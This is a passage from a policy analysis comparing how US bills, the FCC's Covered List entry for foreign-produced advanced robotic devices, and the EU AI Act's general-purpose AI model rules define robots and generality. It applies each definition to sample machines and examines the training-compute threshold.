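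Accounts of what the House passed differ. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that section 163 would stop the Pentagon from procuring, leasing or operating the covered robots, and that the House left out Moolenaar's plan for a review that could end commercial sales. But *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says the bill requires the Pentagon to begin deciding whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide.

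Both could be right if the review is somewhere other than section 163. Moolenaar had offered the redraft for title XVII, a different part of the bill. The redraft probably did not pass as written, though. The official record for the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the sections of the US Code that the passed text cites, and none is in title 47, on communications. Both versions of Moolenaar's text cite title 47 repeatedly, including for the Covered List. If the House did adopt a review, it most likely used different words, and perhaps a different definition of a robot.

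### Ground vehicles and multi-functional devices

Other bills barely refer to shape in their definitions. Senators Cotton and Schumer introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It covers an "unmanned ground vehicle system". The core of the system is a mechanical device that can move on the ground and operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, based on commands or sensor data. The system includes the device's payload and any external controller. The bill names humanoid robots as one example, alongside remote surveillance vehicles, "autonomous patrol technology" and "mobile robotics".

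FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the bill as covering humanoids and wheeled or tracked vehicles used mainly by police and emergency services. The definition isn't limited to those vehicles, though the sponsors may have had them in mind. The household robot, the pallet humanoid and the robot vacuum all fit, since they move on the ground and respond to sensors. If a Chinese company made the vacuum, a federal agency could not buy it to clean an office, and after a year the agency could not run one it already owned or spend federal grant money on one.

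The exemptions track the security risk more closely than the definition does. Four departments (Homeland Security, Defense, State and Justice) could still use a covered robot in the national interest for certain research, counter-terrorism and investigative purposes. They could also use one that can no longer exchange data with a covered foreign company and poses no cybersecurity risk. This second exemption could cover a disconnected humanoid but not a connected vacuum. Connectivity and cybersecurity risk are more sensible tests than a robot's shape or the number of tasks it can do. Other agencies would get no exemption, even for a disconnected robot.

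The word "multi-functional" appears in S. 5310, the U.S. Senate's *Robotics Supply Chain Improvement Act*. Senators Rounds and Hickenlooper wrote it to support the industry, and its definition of "robotics" has five alternatives:

- programmable, "multi-functional" devices that move materials or tools through variable motions "to perform a variety of tasks";
- programmed, powered mechanisms with some autonomy that move about, handle things or position them;
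- automatically controlled, reprogrammable, "multipurpose" manipulators with at least three programmable axes, for industrial use;
- machines that sense their environment, process what they sense and act directly on their environment; and
- ground vehicles that an operator or supervisor directs from a distance.

Of the five alternatives in S. 5310, the second and third closely follow the ISO vocabulary for robots and industrial robots. Export controls also use "multifunctional" in their definition of a robot, but in S. 5310 the word excludes almost nothing because a machine needs to meet only one alternative. A welding robot with a permanent program might fail the first because it does not perform a variety of tasks, but still qualify under the second. The fourth is broad enough to include a thermostat-controlled heater or an automatic door. The bill excludes only unmanned aircraft, passenger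 vehicles and toys.

Such breadth would be a serious defect in a ban, but it matters less in S. 5310. The bill would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify obstacles to robot development, work with industry on standards and promote the use of robots. It would also require NASA to give priority to licensing its robotics inventions. These provisions would not harm a company if they covered its automatic doors. The breadth is a bigger problem for the yearly reports on how widely firms have adopted robots, because a count that includes doors and heaters would be of little use to Congress.

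The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), which would create an 18-member advisory commission, uses nearly the same five-part definition. It has no exception for toys, but the commission could presumably choose not to consider them.

### Three robots under six definitions

The table assumes that each robot comes from a company the bill would restrict, except for S. 5310, where origin does not matter.

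| Definition | Two-armed household robot on wheels | Pallet-moving humanoid | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid ROBOT Act | Depends on its silhouette | Only if it understands commands in ordinary language | Not covered |
| GUARD Act as introduced | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| GUARD Act as redrafted | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Defence bill, section 163 | Covered | Depends on what its maker designed it for | Not covered |
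| American Security Robotics Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| S. 5310 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The GUARD Act as introduced covers the pallet humanoid but not the household robot, even though the household robot can do far more kinds of work. Section 163 comes closest to covering only the household robot, and its definition is the only one that refers to general purposes. The two broadest definitions cover both robots, but they also cover vacuum cleaners.

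The two factory arms fall only under S. 5310, since neither can move around. The transcription model and the language model are not robots under any of the definitions, and neither was designed to control one.

### Where the bills stand

The defence bill has advanced furthest. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* pairs H.R. 8800 with a Senate bill, S. 4784. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text the House had passed with one that only the Senate's armed services committee had approved. In early December, Congress was still debating what to include, so section 163 is not law and its wording may change.

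The separate bills have moved more slowly. BillTrack50 lists the Humanoid ROBOT Act as introduced on 20 November 2025 and records no vote on it. PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026* lists Moolenaar's bill as in committee. A House subcommittee discussed it the same week the House passed the defence bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). The American Security Robotics Act went to the Senate's homeland security committee in March and has a companion bill in the House. AIP's *Robotics Supply Chain Improvement Act of 2026* records only the introduction of S. 5310 on 6 August.

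The FCC has meanwhile done part of what Moolenaar wanted by adding foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List on 28 July. Whether a device falls in this category depends on its movement and connectivity, whether or not it has legs.

### Classifying hardware and software separately

More broadly, the Foundation for American Innovation objects that legislators use a robot's form as a proxy for its autonomy. New forms keep appearing, so a law that lists today's forms may soon be out of date. One response is to keep revising the list. An amendment offered for the defence bill and published by the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Secretary of Defense review the definition of covered robots every year.

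In *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation prefers to replace the list with two sets of definitions, one for hardware and one for control systems (the software and firmware that govern a robot's behaviour). Legislators can combine definitions from both sets.

The hardware definitions describe what the body can do. A manipulation robot positions an end effector to interact with objects, and a mobile robot travels under its own power on legs, wheels or tracks. A robot that does both is a "mobile manipulation robot". The household robot and the pallet humanoid both belong in this category, and classifying them doesn't require a definition of a human shape. The vacuum is only a mobile robot, and the factory arm is a manipulation robot once it has a tool to position. The proposal avoids "humanoid" as a legal term and warns against "industrial robot"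 and "service robot", which people in the industry use too loosely.

The control-system definitions divide a robot's work into motions, actions and tasks. Changing the angle of a gripper is a motion. Reaching, closing the gripper and lifting make up the action "pick up". Opening a box, picking out items, carrying them and placing them on a shelf make up the task of stocking the shelf. A control system's level of autonomy depends on how much of this work a person has to plan.

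In a non-autonomous system, a person plans both the motions and the actions, either by programming them in advance or by steering the robot remotely. A low-autonomy system plans its own motions and adjusts them to what its sensors detect, but can only choose among action sequences that people have specified. Warehouse robots that steer around obstacles are an example. A high-autonomy system generates its own sequence of actions and decides which objects to interact with. If told to load a dishwasher, it works out which items to pick up and where to put them in the rack.

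A bill could cover robots that are running a high-autonomy system, robots *capable* of running one, or the software alone. If the pallet humanoid follows sequences its programmers wrote, the first kind of bill would not cover it, but the second may.

The hardware version, however, might cover many more robots than its drafters intended. High-autonomy robots normally carry a powerful graphics processor, which an inspector could look for. But according to the proposal itself, action planning could in theory run on remote servers, leaving only motion control on the robot. A fairly ordinary robot with a good network connection might then be "capable" of high autonomy.

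### High autonomy and generality

The high-autonomy level does not measure generality. If the pallet humanoid got new software that let it choose which pallets to move and plan the steps itself, it would go from low to high autonomy but still only move pallets. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's self-driving car also combines high autonomy with low generality.

A robot can also be general without being autonomous. A two-armed robot that a person steers remotely might cook, iron and repair a bicycle, yet its control system is non-autonomous. The owner of a robot with five hundred pre-written household routines would probably call it versatile, but it has at most low autonomy.

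The proposal's levels are meant to measure only autonomy, but autonomy and generality are related in practice. A robot that can work out its own steps from an instruction needs less programming for each new job, so a high-autonomy system is usually easier to extend to other tasks. High autonomy is therefore reasonable evidence of generality, though it would be poor evidence if the developer trained the robot on one job.

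A drafter who wanted to capture generality could add another condition, such as the ability to carry out tasks the developer did not specify in advance. This is close to the definition Gutierrez and colleagues proposed, and it would misclassify the robot trained on two hundred chores in the same way.

Officials would also struggle to check the level. Some robot control models produce movements directly, with no separate list of actions for an inspector to read. The inspector would have to judge from the robot's behaviour whether it was planning its actions or choosing among learned sequences, and the answer could change with the next update.

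### The case for simple wording

A test based on body shape avoids most of these problems. A purchasing officer can count a robot's legs from a photograph, without access to its software, and software updates won't change the count. A company can also tell early in design whether a rule will apply to its product.

Shape is also more relevant to security than the criticism suggests. Someone who takes over a robot can replace or override its software, so the tasks it did on delivery are a poor guide to what an attacker could make it do. The pallet humanoid's body could open doors or pick up tools under different instructions. The GUARD Act's limb count would catch this danger, which a test of the robot's current software would miss.

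Robbins told the subcommittee that Chinese firms shipped about 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, and that Congress should act before these robots become common in the United States. If the aim is to stop one country from dominating a new industry, it makes sense to define the robots roughly as customers do, even if the definition misses some equally risky machines.

None of this justifies the particular shapes in the bills. The Foundation for American Innovation says that wheels are the simplest and most energy-efficient way for a robot to move, and that their main drawback is needing fairly flat ground. Warehouses have flat floors, so the maker of the pallet humanoid could replace its legs with a wheeled base and avoid the GUARD Act as introduced while losing very little. Even if a proxy is easy to check, it is a bad one if a company can avoid it by choosing a cheaper part.

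Legislators could keep the advantages of a physical test by using the proposal's hardware definitions without its autonomy levels. The term "mobile manipulation robot" covers the household robot and the pallet humanoid, whether they roll or walk, and excludes the vacuum and the fixed arms. An official can tell whether a machine qualifies by looking at it. The definition would still include a wheeled warehouse robot that can pick up only one kind of box. It would also exclude a robot dog without an arm, which Moolenaar clearly wants to cover, so a bill would have to name such robots separately. But the ability to both travel and handle objects is a better guide to generality than the number of legs, because a robot that has both abilities can usually do more kinds of work than a robot that has only one.

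## The advanced robotic device barred from US import

The FCC, which regulates American telecommunications, also has power over robots because almost every electronic product gives off radio energy. Such products need the agency's authorisation, which nothing on the Covered List can get, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* of October 2026. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added the category "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The definition covers robot vacuums as well as the humanoids its name suggests, and it does not depend on how many tasks a robot can do.

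### How the Covered List works

Congress provided for the list in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The FCC publishes it, but according to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the agency can change the list only at the direction of national security authorities and must carry out their determinations. For robots, an interagency body convened by the White House sent its determination on 27 July, and the FCC adopted the body's definitions unchanged.

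The earliest entries, from March 2021, name particular companies, such as the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the government has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. It added consumer routers in March 2026, then robots together with power inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), which announced the robot entry, contains the full list.

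A listing blocks only new models. Shops can keep selling robots that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using them. Until at least 1 January 2029, a separate FCC waiver also lets these robots receive software updates that protect consumers. The entry does not affect sales to the federal government. Most of the bills in Congress would instead restrict federal purchases but not retail sales, although the GUARD Act would have used this same list against legged robots.

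The test for whether a robot is "foreign-produced" comes from the rules on federal purchasing, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A robot avoids the label only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, or 75% from 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio is therefore foreign-produced if imported motors, batteries and sensors make up 40% of its component cost. Parts from allied countries also count as foreign. The producer's nationality and the place where the robot was designed make no difference.

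### The definition

Another law firm sets out the definition in Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). An advanced robotic device is a mechanical mobile device, including autonomous mobile robots, humanoids and quadrupeds, that meets all of these conditions:

- it is capable of "locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation, or movement on the ground";
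- it operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, based on commands, sensor data or a combination of them;
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any ground station or docking station; and
- it contains a sensor that can perceive its environment, a component that can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more in either direction, and software that controls autonomous navigation, movement, data collection or remote command.

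A robot does not have to be very advanced to meet these conditions. *FCC Expands the Covered List for Foreign Produced Robotic Devices* (2026), from the testing company Intertek, summarises the first condition as the ability to move or navigate autonomously, but under the fuller wording a robot that only follows remote commands can qualify. The software can include the weights of an AI model, whether the model runs on the robot or elsewhere, but ordinary firmware is enough. The sensor does not have to be a camera. Because 200 kilobits per second is a small fraction of the speed of home Wi-Fi, almost any robot that communicates with a phone app over the home network will meet the speed requirement.

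The weight limit is harder to justify. It presumably exempts toys and small gadgets, but a four-pound robot with a camera can film a living room as well as a five-pound one. Manufacturers at least cannot get under the limit by moving heavy parts from the robot into its dock, because the dock's weight counts too.

Connectivity makes more sense as a threshold, and section 163 of the House's defence bill uses it as one. A company that removed a vacuum's network connection to avoid the rule would annoy customers who like the app, but it would also remove much of the danger.

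### What the entry leaves out

Sidley lists six exclusions. Four are for other kinds of vehicle: connected vehicles of any weight, vehicles that run only on rails, uncrewed aircraft and unmanned underwater vehicles. Sidewalk delivery robots have no such exclusion. Drones have their own entry on the Covered List, and a Commerce Department rule already deals with connected cars linked to China or Russia.

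The fifth exclusion is for regulated medical devices. Cooley (2026), also a law firm, lists surgical instruments, artificial limbs and wheelchairs among its examples. A household robot that helps an elderly person out of a chair would presumably qualify only if it were regulated as a medical device.

The last exclusion, which covers factory arms, is for "fixed, stationary, non-mobile robots for industrial or medical use" in Intertek's wording. Crowell & Moring gives articulated arms and SCARA arms, a type common in assembly work, as examples. The exclusion mostly confirms what the definition already implies, since only a *mobile* device can meet the definition. A robot arm bolted to a café counter to make coffee is neither industrial nor medical, so the exclusion, read literally, doesn't cover it, but the arm still falls outside the definition because it isn't mobile.

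The arm could be covered if an integrator puts it on wheels. Even if its joints, tools and program all stayed the same, the combined machine would move on the ground, and it would probably meet the other conditions as well.

The table shows whether the import bar applies to each physical test machine, assuming the machine is foreign-produced and connected to a network. It also includes an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart that carries loads around a warehouse or factory.

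| Machine | What it can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm without a tool | Many jobs, depending on the tool and program | Excluded |
| Arm fitted for welding | Welding | Excluded |
| Robot vacuum | Cleaning floors | Covered |
| Automated guided vehicle | Carrying loads, often along set paths | Probably covered |
| Two-armed household robot | Varied chores | Covered |
| Pallet-moving humanoid | Moving pallets | Covered |

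The government bars new foreign models of the vacuum but lets in the bare arm, even though the arm is one of the most adaptable machines in the table and the vacuum one of the least. The entry does not apply to the transcription model or the language model because they are not mechanical devices. A robot control model matters only as part of the robot that runs it, and its origin is irrelevant, so an American-built robot with enough American parts can run a Chinese control model without becoming a covered device.

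### Did the drafters mean to cover vacuums?

The FCC's fact sheet described the new category as "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds", which at first suggested that robot vacuums might not be covered. A day later, Schenck (2026), in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*, reported the agency's clarification that they were. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that the government might have banned them "inadvertently", and according to TechRadar's *'We are seeking further clarity'*, the news surprised the big manufacturers.

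The determination makes it unlikely that consumer devices were covered by mistake. Sidley calls them "intended targets rather than collateral", because the interagency body's evidence included a 2026 security flaw that gave outsiders access to the cameras and floor plans of thousands of domestic robots. The law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) puts the reported number at as many as 7,000. The reference to docking stations also suggests that the drafters had vacuums or lawn mowers in mind, although some inspection robots use docks too. The FCC also announced no correction when it updated its guidance on robots in August.

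So the drafters probably meant to cover the vacuum. Whether they were right to cover it and exclude the arm depends on which of their two aims one considers.

The first aim is security against spying and hacking. The interagency body warned that hostile actors could use the data these robots gather "to surveil Americans", or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The worry about surveillance closely fits a vacuum, because it travels through every room, maps the home and sends data over the internet. The worry about remote control applies more to the household robot, because it has arms.

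A fixed arm can record much less because it stays in one place. But it may have cameras and a network connection, and it may work in a plant that makes missiles or medicines. An attacker could also halt production by stopping a row of welding arms, which stopping a vacuum wouldn't do. The security argument therefore supports treating the arm as a smaller privacy risk, but not as safe.

The other aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which the FCC says could "disrupt or degrade the supply chains at a time of their choosing" (quoted in Deseret News' *FCC bans household robots*, 2026). On this argument, the treatment of the two machines looks backwards, because a country that could no longer buy foreign robot arms would struggle to build cars, while losing foreign vacuums would do much less harm. K&L Gates report that the determination describes advanced robotics as critical to reindustrialisation.

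Mobility seems to have decided which machines the ban covers, rather than each machine's value to industry. Cost would be a likely explanation for excluding robotic arms, though the published extracts from the determination don't give it. American factories need arms now, and a ban would raise costs for an industry the government wants to expand. But the same reasoning would protect automated guided vehicles, which factories also need. The FCC instead confirmed on 20 August that these vehicles may be covered even if they follow predefined paths, and in October it had to give the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disruption (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*).

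Other features of the entry also suit industrial policy better than data security. An authorised vacuum with a history of security flaws can stay on sale, while a new foreign model with excellent security needs an exemption to enter the market. The entry does not cover American-made robots, however badly their makers protect data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* calls the measure primarily a national-security action but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. The description of it as market protection seems at least as accurate as the description of it as primarily a national-security action.

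### Conditional Approval

A company can still sell a new foreign-produced robot if the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, finds that the robot does not pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC then exempts the device from the list, so the device can go through equipment authorisation as usual. The Department of Homeland Security can also approve drones, routers and inverters, but only the Department of War can approve robots.

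Applicants must provide much more than evidence of security. According to Sidley, they must disclose ownership, parts and suppliers, along with the country of origin of the robot's design and onboard software. The software's origin can therefore influence approval, although it does not affect whether the robot needs approval. Applicants must also present a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for new jobs, square feet of factory space and investment. A company officer certifies the application, and the company then reports on its progress every quarter. If the company fails to comply, the department can end the approval and permanently bar the company from applying again.

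Applications close on 1 January 2028. After that date, a manufacturer without an approval would have to meet the domestic-content test unless the government changed the entry.

A maker of robot vacuums goes through the same process as a maker of humanoids, and nothing in the published terms makes it easier for single-purpose robots. A small company that sells a simple floor cleaner may find it harder to promise a new American factory than a well-funded humanoid company.

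On 20 November the FCC announced that it had exempted 71 companies across drones, routers, robots and inverters, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In return, the companies had pledged $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs.

### Changes to the drone, inverter and robot entries

The drone entry of December 2025 began as broadly as the robot entry. Within weeks the FCC added temporary exceptions for drones and parts on a Pentagon list of cleared products, and for parts that met the domestic-content test. It has since moved the expiry of these exceptions from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028, and complete drones that meet the test now qualify too. In 2026 it also removed foreign-made toy drones from its own list. McNabb's *FCC Creates New Toy Drone Exemption While Defining a Low-Risk UAS Category* describes that decision as an attempt to clarify which characteristics federal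 officials consider low-risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes a separate government proposal that would tighten the rules by stopping imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that the FCC had already approved.

The FCC corrected its July definition of inverters after about three weeks. That definition covered connected devices that convert current in either direction. On 20 August the FCC limited it to inverters meant to run in parallel with an electric utility, after the Department of War decided that the others posed no risk to the interconnected power system. The FCC also stopped treating inverters as foreign-produced if they qualify for a particular manufacturing tax credit, but it confirmed that a wired connection counts.

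The robot definition has not changed in the same way. Crowell & Moring found it unaltered after the August update, and the guidance on guided vehicles, if anything, made it look broader. Wiley's 27 October roundup describes the inverter entry as limited to "utility-interactive" devices but mentions no such limit for robots.

Officials could make an exception like the one for toy drones. For example, they could exempt vacuums that have no camera or microphone, or that keep their maps on the device. They would not have to rewrite the definition, because the Department of War can clear a whole class of robots as well as a single model.

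## General-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

The FCC's import bar applies to a robot control model only as part of the robot that runs it. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, whatever product they end up in. The Act's definition of these models contains no numbers, so the European Commission has published a simpler test based on training compute and on what the model can produce. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, although those whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027.

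### The definition in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that:

- "displays significant generality";
- is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"; and
- "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".

The Act does not explain how generality differs from the ability to do a wide range of tasks, though the two sound the same. According to Recital 98, part of the Act's preamble, a model should count as having both if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Recital 99, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes, gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Neither recital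 sets a minimum number of tasks or explains how to tell two tasks apart.

Article 3(63) mentions self-supervision only as an included case, so a model trained another way can also qualify. The word "competently" makes the definition partly a test of capability.

Intended purpose largely determines whether an AI system is high-risk, but it is not part of the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A broad language model sold as a tool for drafting contracts is still a general-purpose AI model if it can competently do many other things. The European Commission accepts that a model may have significant generality even if its developer fine-tuned it to be particularly good at one task.

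A model can count as general-purpose however it is supplied, whether by download, over the internet or as a physical copy. It doesn't have to be built into several products already, since the definition only requires that this be possible.

The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, the exclusion ends once the model goes on the market, and the Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Releasing a chatbot or phone app that contains the model counts. Using the model internally may also count, if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects people's rights.

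### Models and general-purpose AI systems

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both definitions unchanged.

A general chatbot built on a general-purpose AI model is a general-purpose AI system under Article 3(66). If a recipe assistant built on the same model can only suggest recipes, it is not a general-purpose AI system, although the model inside it is still a general-purpose AI model. A voice assistant assembled from several single-task models is also excluded, however many tasks it can do, because it has no general-purpose AI model.

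The provider of a general-purpose model has duties because of what the model can do, even before anyone has chosen a use for it. The duties of a system's provider depend mostly on the system's purpose. A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot has to comply with both sets of rules.

### The Commission's indicative test

Many companies have to work out whether they have a general-purpose AI model, so the Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check. It decided that a list of tasks was not feasible, given how widely models' abilities and uses vary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), adopted on 18 July 2025, instead contain an indicative test with two conditions:

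- the model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP; and
- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Text includes computer code. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually do less, but includes them because they can produce so many kinds of picture.

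In exceptional cases, a model that meets the test is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the test is general-purpose because it has both qualities. Like the guidelines on high-risk systems, these guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission applies the test to ten imaginary models. All but one have a training compute of 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

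| What the model learned to do | Meets the test, according to the Commission | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Language, from a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Language, with only 10^22 FLOP and few abilities | No | No |
| Transcribe speech | Yes | No |
| Read text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | No |
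| Generate music with lyrics | Yes | No |
| Generate sound effects | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather or physical systems | No | No |

For the specialised models, the answer in the last column holds only if the model can competently perform no more than a narrow set of tasks. The sound-effects model, for example, can also generate speech, but the speech is too poor to stay consistent through a brief conversation.

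Six of the ten models meet the test but fall outside the definition. The Commission presumably chose the examples to explain the exception, so this proportion is not an error rate. Still, it suggests that the test identifies large generative models better than general-purpose ones.

The two image-editing examples are puzzling because the test refers to text-to-image models, whereas a program that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The Commission nevertheless treats it as meeting the test because it "can generate images". Both examples would be classified the same way even if they failed the test, but a company with a versatile image editor that takes no text cannot be sure whether its editor meets it.

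There is also no example of the opposite exception, a model that fails the test but is still general-purpose. One would have been particularly useful to robot companies.

### Calculating training compute

The Commission approximates the training compute of a common type of large language model as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

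One of the real but unnamed models in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. The table compares this model with three others.

| Model in the guidelines | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
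| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

The threshold is meant to match the one billion parameters in Recital 98, since the Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of that size trained on a large amount of data. The match is loose, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Model A has nearly four billion parameters but falls below the threshold, while Model C has only 600 million and exceeds it because its developer used about eleven times as much text as Model A's. A model with exactly one billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

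A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In an example from the guidelines, an image generator took 200,000 processor-hours, or 720 million processor-seconds. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

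Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that arrives at 8 × 10^22 FLOP might have a model that is above the threshold. Such a small difference should not matter much, because the test is only indicative.

### Why the threshold rose from 10^22

The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its spring 2025 consultation draft, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes in comparing the two versions. A one-billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold if trained on less than 2 trillion tokens.

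The draft's reference list of models with about a billion parameters included several trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later removed them because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models now on the list were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP.

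This reason has more to do with who trains small models than with what the models can do. A university's model may be just as general as a company's model of the same size, and the Act already excludes pure research models until they go on the market. The higher figure is easier to defend as a way to spare small developers paperwork. The law firm Freshfields notes that fewer models are now presumed to qualify, but the rules still cover a good part of the industry. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the new compute threshold and another 126 that might have.

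### Transcription, language and movement

The Commission gives the example of a large transcription model. The model meets the test for a general-purpose AI model because it produces text and took a great deal of compute to train, but it isn't one if it can only transcribe. Teaching it new languages or medical vocabulary would not change that. The provider would find it harder to claim the exception if it also taught the model to translate, summarise and answer questions about recordings, but the guidelines don't specify how many added tasks would be too many.

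The downloadable language model is a general-purpose AI model if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, as any large model of recent years would have been. A small version trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would fall below this threshold, but if it could still competently write, translate, summarise and code, its provider should treat it as general-purpose under the exception.

The household robot's control model is harder to classify because its output is movement, and none of the Commission's examples controls a robot. The closest examples are models that play video games or simulate physical systems. They fail the test, however much compute was used to train them, because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. A model that only moves a robot fails for the same reason.

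The model could still qualify as general-purpose under the exception. The European Commission accepts that a model may achieve significant generality within a single kind of output "if the modality is flexible enough", and mentions text, audio, images and video. Movement isn't among these examples, but the movements of two arms in a home are flexible. The robot folds laundry and loads dishwashers, which most people would call distinct tasks. A model that can also adapt to other robots, as Google DeepMind's does, can be built into a variety of products. A company could argue that these chores are variations on picking things up and putting them down. The argument for calling the model general-purpose seems stronger, but its provider has little reason to make that argument.

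The model came from an image-and-text model that can answer questions in words. If it can still do this, it may meet the output condition after all.

In its guidelines, the Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that fine-tunes its own general-purpose language model to control robots therefore arguably still has the same general-purpose AI model. If another company does the fine-tuning, it generally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Two nearly identical robot control models could therefore have different legal statuses, depending on which company fine-tuned them.

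The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models don't apply to robots' bodies. A humanoid robot may have a body that suits many jobs, but if its software only lets it move pallets and contains no broader model, it has no general-purpose AI model. A bare factory arm has none either.

### Compute as a proxy for generality

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers a test that includes it the most suitable approach at present. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, so one threshold can replace two. Providers can estimate it fairly easily, and they can do so before training starts because they have to plan and reserve the hardware, whereas they can measure a model's abilities only once it exists.

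The most basic objection is that compute measures how much training a model received, not how varied that training was. A chess program and a language model can each take 10^24 FLOP to train. Only the test's condition on outputs separates them, so the test relies largely on that condition to identify generality. The condition works reasonably well for software that people use on a screen, but the ability to perform a wide range of physical tasks does not count toward meeting it.

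Compute also becomes a worse guide to generality over time. As training methods become more efficient, developers need fewer operations to give a model the same abilities, so a growing number of general-purpose models will fall below a fixed threshold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, has a similar effect because the guidelines let a provider leave the larger model's training compute out of the small model's total, even though the small model's abilities come partly from the larger one.

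Wang and colleagues object that compute is a poor proxy for harm. That is a good reason not to base every duty on compute, but a weaker objection to a test meant only to identify models that people could use in many ways.

The test's two kinds of error have different consequences. A provider whose transcription model is wrongly included has to explain that the model only transcribes, which is not difficult. But if the test misses a general model, the provider may never look at the full definition, and the companies that build on the model may not get the information they need. Lowering the threshold would catch more small language models and give their developers more paperwork, but it would still miss robot control models that don't produce language.

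### Measuring generality directly

An alternative is to test what models can do. In October 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six external studies on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that their subjects include training compute thresholds and the role of safety benchmarks. The studies do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

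The most relevant is by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They break the Act's definition down into parts that an evaluator can measure, using four areas of cognitive ability:

- attention and scan, which covers searching for and focusing on relevant information;
- comprehension and compositional expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and
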